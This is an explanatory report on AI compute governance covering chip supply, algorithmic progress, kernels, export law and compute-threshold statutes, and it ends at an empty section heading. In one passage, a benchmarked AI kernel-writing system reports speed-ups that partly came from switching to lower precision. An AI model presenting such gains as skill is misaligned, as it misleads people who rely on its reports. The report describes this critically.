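# Hardware and Software in AI Governance: Why They Are Hard to Separate, and Which Proposals Restrict Chips

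## Chips, algorithms and the sources of AI progress

AI governance is the laws, norms and institutions through which governments and companies steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns hardware, the specialised chips on which developers build and run AI systems. AI systems also improve through software, above all through better algorithms, which are the methods that turn data and calculation into a working system. Governments can count chips and stop them at a border, but they can hardly do this with algorithms. However, neither works without the other, and chips of the same kind also render video games, run scientific simulations and handle ordinary business computing. Such goods are usually called dual-use because they have both civilian uses and uses that bear on security.

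### Chips, training and inference

Most AI systems in use today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, computers run large amounts of data through the network and gradually adjust the weights. In inference, the trained model performs a task, such as answering a question or writing code. Both consist of huge amounts of simple arithmetic, much of which can be done in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images on a screen, suit this kind of work. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, date the present era of AI from about 2010 to 2012, when researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs.

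Manufacturers now sell data-centre GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, for servers, and consumer GPUs for personal computers, mostly for games. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chip" to mean a high-end data-centre chip aimed at AI work. This definition excludes consumer GPUs, although they can do the same kind of arithmetic.

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of AI chips. They constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights, so a training cluster needs fast links between chips as well as fast chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking. Running one copy of a finished model, known as inference, may take only a few dozen chips, and the copy sends out little besides text. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*,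 Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a group of 128 chips with fast links inside and very slow links to the outside. It could serve users with text but could not usefully join a large training run. Inference still uses a lot of computing power in total, because popular systems run many copies. In estimates from around 2020, it accounted for 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning and 90% of the machine-learning workload at Amazon's cloud business.

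Compute is the calculation that goes into training or running a system. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single arithmetic step. They measure hardware speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, which relates to FLOP as speed relates to distance. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations and any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, on the order of 100,000 H100s. At its full rated speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or eleven to twelve days. Real clusters run well below their rated speed, and at a third of it the same run would take about five weeks.

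A limit in FLOP therefore applies to a model and a limit in FLOP/s to a machine, and even a slow machine can reach any total given enough time. Both kinds of limit also become outdated quickly. No publicly known model had passed 10²⁶ FLOP when Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site were used for a single training run at a third of its rated speed, it would pass 10²⁶ FLOP, the old reporting threshold, in under two and a half days.

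### Where the progress comes from

A developer who wants a better model can spend more on chips, buy chips that do more calculation per dollar, or find methods that reach the same result with less calculation. Researchers call the last of these algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes better data and better training techniques under it. The contributions multiply:

effective compute = spending × calculation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

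Effective compute here means the amount of calculation the old methods would have needed to match the new model. Because the terms multiply, the fair way to compare them is on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding and each tenfold increase counts as one step.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, and that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that spending on more chips and on longer use of them has grown about 3.4x a year. This is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs grow 3.5x a year. A common estimate for algorithmic progress is 3x a year, which means a developer needs a third of the compute to match the previous year's result.

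| Source of growth | Factor per year | Base-10 logarithm | Share of the total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips (calculation per dollar) | 1.49 | 0.17 | 15% |
| More spending (more chips, longer runs) | 3.36 | 0.53 | 45% |
| Better algorithms | 3 | 0.48 | 41% |
| All together | 15 | 1.18 | 100% |

Better chips contribute the least by a wide margin. Using older data, Rahman (2024) gave a rate of 1.3x a year in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*. That rate would cut their share to 10%. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if training compute keeps growing at 5x a year, the largest models of 2030 could use roughly 3,000 times more of it than today's. Compounding widens the gap, so over five years better chips would contribute a factor of about 7 to that increase, and extra spending a factor of more than 400.

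The yearly rate of 1.49x (90% interval 1.36x to 1.66x) is an average over uneven progress. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The rate is also based on specification sheets, and performance on real workloads can be much better or worse.

Counting chips and training time gives a similar result. Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute since 2018, about 4.2x a year, into faster chips (1.41x), more chips (1.69x) and longer training runs (1.53x). On a log scale, faster chips account for a little over a quarter of that growth, compared with almost exactly a quarter of the 5x growth in the dollar accounting. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, a limit that frontier runs would reach around 2027 on the present trend. After that, developers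 would have to add chips faster or accept slower growth in training compute.

All this describes the largest training runs. Better chips matter more for the industry as a whole. The total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and a 1.49x gain per dollar would account for over two fifths of that growth on a log scale. This fraction is rough because the periods do not match exactly, but it is a reason not to dismiss chip quality based on the table alone.

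The algorithmic term is the least certain. The 3x figure comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from bulk data. Researchers dispute this figure. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates about 1.6x for fixed data and model size. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates 16x to 60x for recent years. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that sources differ by an order of magnitude. Using 1.6x or 60x in the table greatly changes the share attributed to algorithms, but the share attributed to better chips stays between 7% and 19%.

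### What restricting hardware can mean

A policy that "restricts hardware" may limit who gets chips, how many exist, or how good they become. The table roughly compares the effects each kind of restriction would have.

Rules about who gets chips, such as a ban on exports to a particular country, do not change the world's supply, because the manufacturer can sell the chips to another buyer. Such a rule slows one buyer relative to the others, and whether it slows AI overall depends on what the other buyers do with the chips.

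Limits on how many chips exist restrict the chip stock, the number of AI chips in the world weighted by performance. They affect the spending term, the largest in the table, because developers cannot buy chips that have not been made. Chips already in data centres would keep working. If spending stopped growing and the other two terms kept growing at the same rates, effective compute for the largest runs would still rise about 4.5x a year instead of 15x.

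Limits on chip performance, such as a ban on designs above a certain speed, stop hardware progress but still let factories make more of the existing chips. Removing better chips from the table and leaving the other factors unchanged gives growth of about 10x a year. A developer could make up the difference by buying more of the older chips, though this would cost more and use more electricity.

These calculations assume that each term is independent of the others, which is doubtful. Researchers use compute to test new algorithmic ideas, as Sastry and colleagues point out, so fewer chips could also mean fewer new methods. Multiplying the rates also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that suggest otherwise. The figures of 4.5x and 10x are therefore best used only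 to rank the two limits.

### Why governments turned to compute

By early 2024, governments were regularly using compute as a target of policy. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) lists US export controls on advanced chips, the US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the EU AI Act's extra duties for models above 10²⁵ operations, and chip subsidies of about $50 billion each in the US and the EU. Sastry and colleagues explain why compute appeals to policymakers by pointing to four properties of AI chips.

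Large concentrations of chips are detectable because a big data centre covers up to several football fields, costs up to several billion dollars, and needs building permits and a lot of power. But finding the building does not reveal what happens inside, and most large data centres also do work unrelated to AI. A determined state might also put one underground. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret sites, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many locations.

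Chips are also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip running one customer's job cannot run another's at the same time.

An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, but speed alone can be misleading. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6x in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6x.

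Finally, the supply chain is concentrated in very few firms. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia held more than 90% of the data-centre GPU design market when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Its position is somewhat weaker when all kinds of AI chips are counted. Its products accounted for about 80% of the spending that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, and shipments of Google's rival chips, which Broadcom supplies, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. So far, concentration is easing in design, where new competitors can enter more easily than in manufacturing.

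Unlike a chip, an algorithm is something any number of people can use at once, and a published paper is easy to copy even after its authors take the original down. The US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s and failed. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, but rate algorithms low on detectability and middling on the other three. The middling ratings seem right, since a company can keep a method secret for a while, and they expect leading developers to become more secretive. Secrecy protects a company's lead but gives a regulator nothing to inspect. Trained models are also hard to control, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model on far fewer chips than its training took.

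Several of the study's authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate both it and its competitors. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the study, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion about this healthy. They also acknowledge that the case for governing compute weakens over time. As chips and algorithms improve, any given capability needs less money and power, so it becomes harder to detect and to withhold. They expect the most capable models to remain governable as long as more compute keeps producing better results, because few actors can afford the largest training runs. Small specialised systems may fall outside such governance altogether. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human expert, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, less than a thousandth of the American reporting threshold. A rule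 strict enough to cover a system of that size would also cover many harmless ones.

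## Why hardware and software cannot be cleanly separated

The formula for effective compute has one term for chips and another for algorithms. Several improvements that made today's AI systems affordable do not fit neatly under either, because engineers designed the method for a particular chip or the chip for a particular method.

### Smaller numbers

A computer stores each number in a fixed quantity of bits. Sixteen bits can represent at most 65,536 different values, eight bits 256, and four bits 16. Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory and need simpler circuits, so a chip can process more of them per second. According to *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024), an H100 can process twice as many per second at 8 bits as at 16. Nvidia introduced an 8-bit format, FP8, with the Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100, and a 4-bit format with the next generation,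 Blackwell.

Halving the bits also loses detail, which not every program can tolerate. Language models contain a few numbers far larger than the rest. If a program scales everything so that the largest number fits into 8 bits, many of the small ones round to zero. Shah and colleagues gave each block of numbers its own scale factor and spread the outliers over many values before rounding, which cut the error to less than half that of a plain 8-bit version. They also had to rearrange data in memory, because the H100 accepts 8-bit inputs in only one of the two layouts it accepts for 16-bit inputs. Their 8-bit program reached almost 1,200 trillion operations per second, compared with up to 740 trillion at 16 bits, a gain of about 1.6x rather than the 2x on the specification sheet.

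Training is a harder test than a single calculation because rounding errors can build up over many steps. *FP8-LM* (2023) reported 8-bit training on H100s that matched 16-bit training without any change to the learning rate or similar settings. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) also found almost no loss of quality on reasoning tests. But each new chip brings its own constraints. Blackwell's low-precision instructions require scale factors along the direction in which the chip adds numbers. Training uses each matrix in two multiplications that add in different directions, so a program would normally keep two rounded copies of each matrix. *FLAMIA* (2026) avoids this by giving 32 consecutive pieces of text one shared scale factor, a group size that comes from the chip's format and not from the mathematics of the model.

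Any split of the 2x gain between hardware and algorithmic progress is a convention, because the gain appears only when a developer has both the H100 and the 8-bit method. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that the method brings no speed-up on an A100, the generation before the H100. When an H100 runs an old 16-bit program, its 8-bit circuits go unused. A price-performance figure based on 8-bit speeds credits the whole gain to the chip, while one based on 16-bit speeds leaves it out. US export rules avoid having to split the gain by using a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's top speed by the bit length of its numbers.

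### The same mathematics in a different order

Attention is the step in which a language model calculates how much each token (a word or part of a word) matters to every other token. For a text of N tokens, this produces an N × N table of scores, and a function called softmax turns each row into weights that add up to one. In a test in *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), with 64 texts of 1,024 tokens and 16 attention calculations per text, the tables held about a billion scores. That is too many to fit in the very fast memory beside an A100 chip's processors, which holds about 20 megabytes. The chip's main memory is much larger but roughly ten times slower.

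Standard programs write the scores to the main memory, read them back to apply softmax, write out the weights, and read those back too. FlashAttention works through the table in tiles small enough to stay in the fast memory. The obstacle is that softmax needs a whole row at once, because it divides by a sum over the row. The program gets round this by keeping two running numbers for each row: m, the largest score so far, and ℓ, the sum of e^(score − m) over the scores so far. When it combines two tiles, it computes

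m = max(m₁, m₂)

ℓ = e^(m₁ − m) × ℓ₁ + e^(m₂ − m) × ℓ₂

and rescales the partial result to match. After the last tile the answer is the one standard attention would have given. During training the program needs the scores a second time, and it calculates them again because that is quicker than fetching them.

| Attention on an A100 | Standard | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
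| Main-memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention does 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but finishes almost six times sooner, so anyone who judged the two methods by FLOP alone would pick the slower one. Dao and colleagues also proved that FlashAttention's memory traffic grows in proportion to N²d²/M, where N is the number of tokens, d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token in the calculation, and M is the size of the chip's fast memory. The algorithm's memory traffic therefore depends on the chip it runs on.

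This makes FlashAttention awkward to classify. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tried to score it by compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute an older method needs than a newer one to reach the same result. By their formal definition the gain is 1x, meaning no gain, although they put the practical speed-up at 2x to 4x. In their training runs, the larger of two small models took 320 minutes with FlashAttention and 484 without. They classify it as an algorithm that helps at any scale, but note that it depends heavily on the layout of modern GPUs. That classification seems fair as long as nearly everyone trains on GPUs.

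There are other examples. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models and found that nine had taken a negligible number of FLOP to develop. Some of these did the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could check them without training a whole model, but they still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Developing one of them, ZeRO, a way of spreading a model over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s. A limit on total FLOP would hardly have affected that work, but a tight limit on the number of chips might have stopped it.

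Software that fits one chip well may not fit the next. FlashAttention-2 used only 35% of an H100's capacity, while well-tuned matrix multiplication reaches 80–90%. One reason is that the H100 can do 989 trillion matrix operations per second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials, which attention needs for its softmax step. Attention requires far fewer exponentials than multiplications, but the exponentials can still take half as long as the multiplications. Shah and colleagues had one group of threads compute exponentials while another multiplied, which, together with other changes, raised utilisation to as much as 75%.

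Blackwell then doubled the speed of multiplication without speeding up exponentials to match. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), FlashAttention-4 therefore replaces exponentials with polynomial approximations that faster parts of the chip can handle. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, rewrote the program again and improved performance on the same chip by a further 7.3% on average, though one common case became slightly slower. Even chips that share a name can need different code. *MpFA* (2026) reports that programs written for consumer Blackwell GPUs cannot make full use of the data-centre version.

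### The hardware lottery

In these examples, programmers adapted a method to an existing chip. Chips can also influence which methods researchers pursue. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, including backpropagation, which works out how to adjust the network's weights. But the general-purpose processors of the time handled instructions largely in sequence and fetched data through a narrow channel, so they were very bad at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. GPUs, built for video games, happened to be good at them. Hooker cites a 2012 Google experiment that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images.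 A year later, other researchers solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, also fits this pattern, although Hooker's essay does not discuss it. Earlier recurrent networks read a text one token at a time, and each step needed the result of the one before. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Attention Is All You Need* that this "precludes parallelization" within a training example. A transformer layer needs the same number of sequential steps however long the text is. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight GPUs. They also chose between two ways of computing attention with similar theoretical complexity, and picked the one that could use existing, highly optimised matrix-multiplication code.

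GPUs were probably not the only reason the transformer succeeded, since it also beat the best earlier systems at English-to-German translation by a clear margin. But Sanderson and colleagues cite research in which an older type of recurrent network was more efficient at small scale, which suggests that the transformer's advantage depends on plentiful parallel hardware. Hooker admits that it is hard to test how an idea would have done on different chips.

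Her stronger evidence concerns ideas that did not catch on. Capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. By her figures, a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so manufacturers build for algorithms that already have paying users. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned to the transformer could shut out rival designs in the same way.

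### The software that comes with a chip

A GPU needs several layers of software to do anything useful. Firmware is code stored on the device that starts it up and manages its power, memory and clock speed. The driver lets the computer's operating system send work to the chip. Programming platforms, such as Nvidia's CUDA, and libraries of ready-made routines for operations like matrix multiplication run on top of these layers. A competitor could build equally fast chips and still sell few of them if this software were missing.

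These layers decide how much a given chip can do, and they can change after the sale. Shah and colleagues released their program for free in July 2024, and H100 owners could then run the forward pass of attention 1.5 to 2 times faster on the same chips. A government's count of H100s would not have changed. Software can also reduce a chip's capability. In 2021 Nvidia sold a consumer GPU, the RTX 3060, whose driver and firmware roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia then accidentally published a driver that removed the limit.

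Licence terms also restrict how chips and software are used. Since 2017, Nvidia's licence for its consumer driver has barred most use in data centres, although the chips would work there. The CUDA licence forbids customers from translating compiled CUDA programs to run on other companies' chips. These terms deter only people who fear a lawsuit, which probably excludes smugglers and foreign militaries.

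Drivers and firmware have features of both hardware and software. They ship with the product, and the hardware can block firmware that lacks the manufacturer's digital signature, which is why several proposals would build limits on AI use into them. But they are still programs, so the manufacturer can rewrite them remotely, and a skilled attacker may be able to as well.

### AI systems that write chip code and design chips

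A kernel is a program that carries out one operation, such as attention, on a chip. Tuning kernels to a chip has long been work for a few specialists. *CuBridge* (2026) notes that high-quality GPU code makes up less than 0.1% of one large collection of code used to train models, and that leading models did poorly on standard tests of writing it. Models' results at writing kernels in 2026 are mixed, but some are already useful.

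*MaxKernel* (2026) describes AI agents whose kernels for Google's chips ran 1.62 times faster on average than the output of Google's automatic optimiser. The kernels in *CuTeGen* (2026) averaged 1.71 times the speed of standard routines in PyTorch, a widely used AI library. A rival system in the same comparison averaged 0.89 times, so its kernels were slower than the standard routines. In 24% of the cases where the rival reported a speed-up, it had switched to lower-precision numbers, so part of its apparent programming skill was again a gain from the number format.

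Speed-ups over generic code, including the figures from *MaxKernel* and *CuTeGen*, do not show that AI systems have overtaken the best human programmers. *AdaExplore* (2026) produced a kernel for a simple scaling operation that was 1.75 times faster than an expert's. For a form of attention, however, only 11 of 50 attempts passed the correctness checks, and the best of those was 18 times faster than the PyTorch version but still 6.5 times slower than the expert one.

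Small gains can still matter across a large fleet of computers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to search for better programs, found a scheduling rule that freed an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. In addition, it changed the hardware by finding redundant logic in an arithmetic circuit of Google's AI chips, the kind of hardware that AlphaEvolve itself runs on.

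AI agents have begun to design whole chips as well. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, report that their company's agent turned a 219-word specification into the complete layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. They compare its performance to that of a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) claimed that a chip for running AI models had been designed in 80 hours. That chip was designed around FlashAttention, an algorithm that began as a way to work around the limits of a GPU's memory. Both results are the developers' own claims, and both are designs that a factory would still have to manufacture.

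### What the law can reach

The law treats a chip very differently from a published algorithm. A chip is a good, so the US Commerce Department can require a licence to export it, customs officers can seize it, and a court can order its owner to hand it over. The Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on dual-use exports, generally do not apply to published information and software, except for some encryption software, or to basic research that scientists intend to publish. They can apply to unpublished technology, including the know-how for making advanced chips. The department's January 2025 rule on exporting the weights of very large AI models excluded published weights, and in May the department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

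Congress could narrow the exemption for published work, but the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, would be an obstacle. A paper that explains a training method consists of prose and equations, and courts presume that requiring official permission before publication, known as a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. It is less clear whether the same protection covers a working program.

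That question came up in the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a book on cryptography but required a licence for a disk containing the book's source code. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in his favour because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

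The protection has limits. Courts let governments regulate what code does under a more lenient test than the one for bans on ideas. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting it online. National security can strengthen the government's case further. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, though the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The Supreme Court has never decided how far protection for source code extends. Model weights would probably have a weaker claim to protection than source code, since people don't read billions of numbers to learn an idea.

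The First Amendment also protects publishing a method far more than using it. A state may ban a dangerous training run even if anyone can read how to do it. The constitutional objection to a ban on AI research would be strongest where the ban covered papers and discussion. Outside the United States, the argument depends on each country's law.

Chip rules face some of these problems too when they cover firmware. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, expect companies to object on privacy grounds if a government requires monitoring code on chips. They cite a 2016 case in which the FBI demanded Apple's help unlocking a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple argued, among other things, that an order to write new software would compel it to speak. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court could decide, so the question remains open.

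Chips are nevertheless easier to restrict, both in law and in practice, and governments restrict them even when their real concern is what a model can do. These restrictions also affect software. A limit on chip speed makes methods like FlashAttention more valuable, because they get more work out of the chips a developer can still buy. It may also push researchers towards algorithms that suit those chips, much as GPUs once favoured neural networks. Restricting methods would likewise affect chips, since a developer without 8-bit training methods can use only half of an H100's top speed. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, concludes that a lasting halt to AI development would need controls on both chips and research. Among other measures, he suggests monitoring who uses chip-design programs, which would control software in order to limit hardware.

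## Proposals that regulate models and leave chips unrestricted

Some proposals leave chips unrestricted, even though governments can control chips more easily than software. One group puts legal duties on the companies that develop the largest models and uses compute only to decide which models those duties cover. Other writers think chips are the wrong target and want governments to regulate how people use AI, control access to models, or make society better able to withstand misuse.

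### Measuring a training run

A training compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a model's developer takes on extra duties. A developer can estimate a model's total before training starts, from two numbers it has to choose anyway:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mostly the network's weights. For every token, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the network makes its prediction. Calculating corrections to the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

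Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta reported the same total, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but well below the 10²⁶ used in American laws.

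For models that send each token through only part of the network, the formula should count only the parameters used for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, so its training compute is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 671 billion would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

An outsider can also estimate the total from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that an A100 running at its full rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that speed, Llama's training would take a single A100 about 200,000 weeks, and it would take longer at realistic speeds. A cloud company can make this estimate from its billing records without seeing the customer's model or data.

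The two methods can give different totals. FlashAttention, for example, calculates its attention scores a second time during training. A count taken from the hardware includes these repeated operations, but the formula leaves them out. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that no standard method exists but consider the details unimportant while the largest runs grow about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 13% difference amounts to about a month of growth. An 8-bit operation also counts the same as a 16-bit one, so a developer who switches to 8-bit training can finish sooner without changing the number of operations counted under the law.

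Which stages of training count toward the compute total matters more. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because later fine-tuning usually adds about 1% and many other companies fine-tune the same model again. The American state laws also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The EU AI Act's explanatory text also mentions the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The 1% figure predates the long reinforcement-learning runs behind today's reasoning models, so the broader count now looks better.

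### The laws that use thresholds

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Tell the government about training runs, security measures and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
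| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to New York's, plus yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission may change this threshold, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically. The paper cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly.

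California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers of duties. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train the world's largest model and have only the first tier of duties.

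The two tiers result partly from bargaining. A California State Assembly analysis lists changes that lawmakers made in response to opponents, including raising the revenue limit from $100 million and removing models below the compute threshold from the bill. The final text states that smaller models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

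New York began with a stricter law. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models that had passed 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered smaller models derived from these, if the developer had spent at least $5 million making them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Amendments in March 2026 removed the cost test, the clause on derived models, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

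Dropping the $100 million cost test made the law broader. Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million in 2024, so even then the test would have exempted a model just above the compute threshold. As chips improve, $100 million buys more computation each year, so the test would have exempted increasingly large training runs.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which copies California's definition of a frontier model but adds the audits that New York had dropped. Auditors must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie the auditors' pay to the audit's result.

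None of these laws caps the size of a training run or the number of chips a company may own. New York and Illinois come closest to licensing by requiring registration. Large developers there may not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The revoked federal order came closer to regulating hardware, but it only required owners of very large clusters with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second to report them.

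All these laws depend on what developers report about themselves. Ansari found that no jurisdiction had an independent technical way to check the figures. Cloud billing records could help, and so could software that recognises AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic. One such program reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has tested it systematically against customers who disguise their work. According to *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, secret training is unlikely because few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That is plausible for a company that could lose investors and customers, but less plausible for a state.

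### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler connect training compute to risk indirectly, through a series of correlations. More training compute usually lowers a model's loss, the measure of its prediction errors. A lower loss usually comes with greater capabilities, which allow more serious misuse and encourage people to rely on the model more. Each correlation is imperfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

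Training compute is a crude measure of a model's danger, but it is useful because it is cheap to calculate and available early. Capability tests measure danger more directly, but they are expensive and require a finished model. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that stricter duties should be based on better measures. Under their proposal, a developer whose model passes a compute threshold would have to notify the regulator, test the model and take a few precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft. The test results would then determine which costly safeguards the developer must keep and which precautions it could drop as unnecessary.

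Other areas of law work similarly. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create. This threshold limits the requirement to platforms large enough to justify the expense of an assessment, though their size does not prove they are harmful.

Compute also has an advantage over benchmark scores, which a developer can lower on purpose. A developer who uses less compute to avoid the law, with the same methods, ends up with a weaker model. A compute threshold also spares small companies from regulation because compute is expensive. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, which they describe as optimistic, reaching the EU threshold would cost about $7 million. Most university groups would therefore be exempt, although the threshold will cover smaller organisations as prices fall.

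Some critics want to replace compute thresholds with direct tests of every model. Transformer argues that somebody would still have to decide which models to test, and that testing all of them would burden start-ups most. User numbers can't guide that choice before a model is released. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, questioned compute thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but a year later he signed SB 53, which uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

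It is harder to justify a particular compute threshold than to justify using one. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold over time. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a model at the EU threshold could match one at the American threshold after a little over two years, or after almost five at the lower estimate of 1.6x a year. But Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise a threshold, since experience may show that models of a given size are safe, and falling compute prices bring more companies above the threshold.

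The number of models above the compute threshold is likely to grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of more than 200 above 10²⁶ by 2030. A rule written for a handful of companies could therefore come to cover much of the industry without being amended.

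### Hooker's objection

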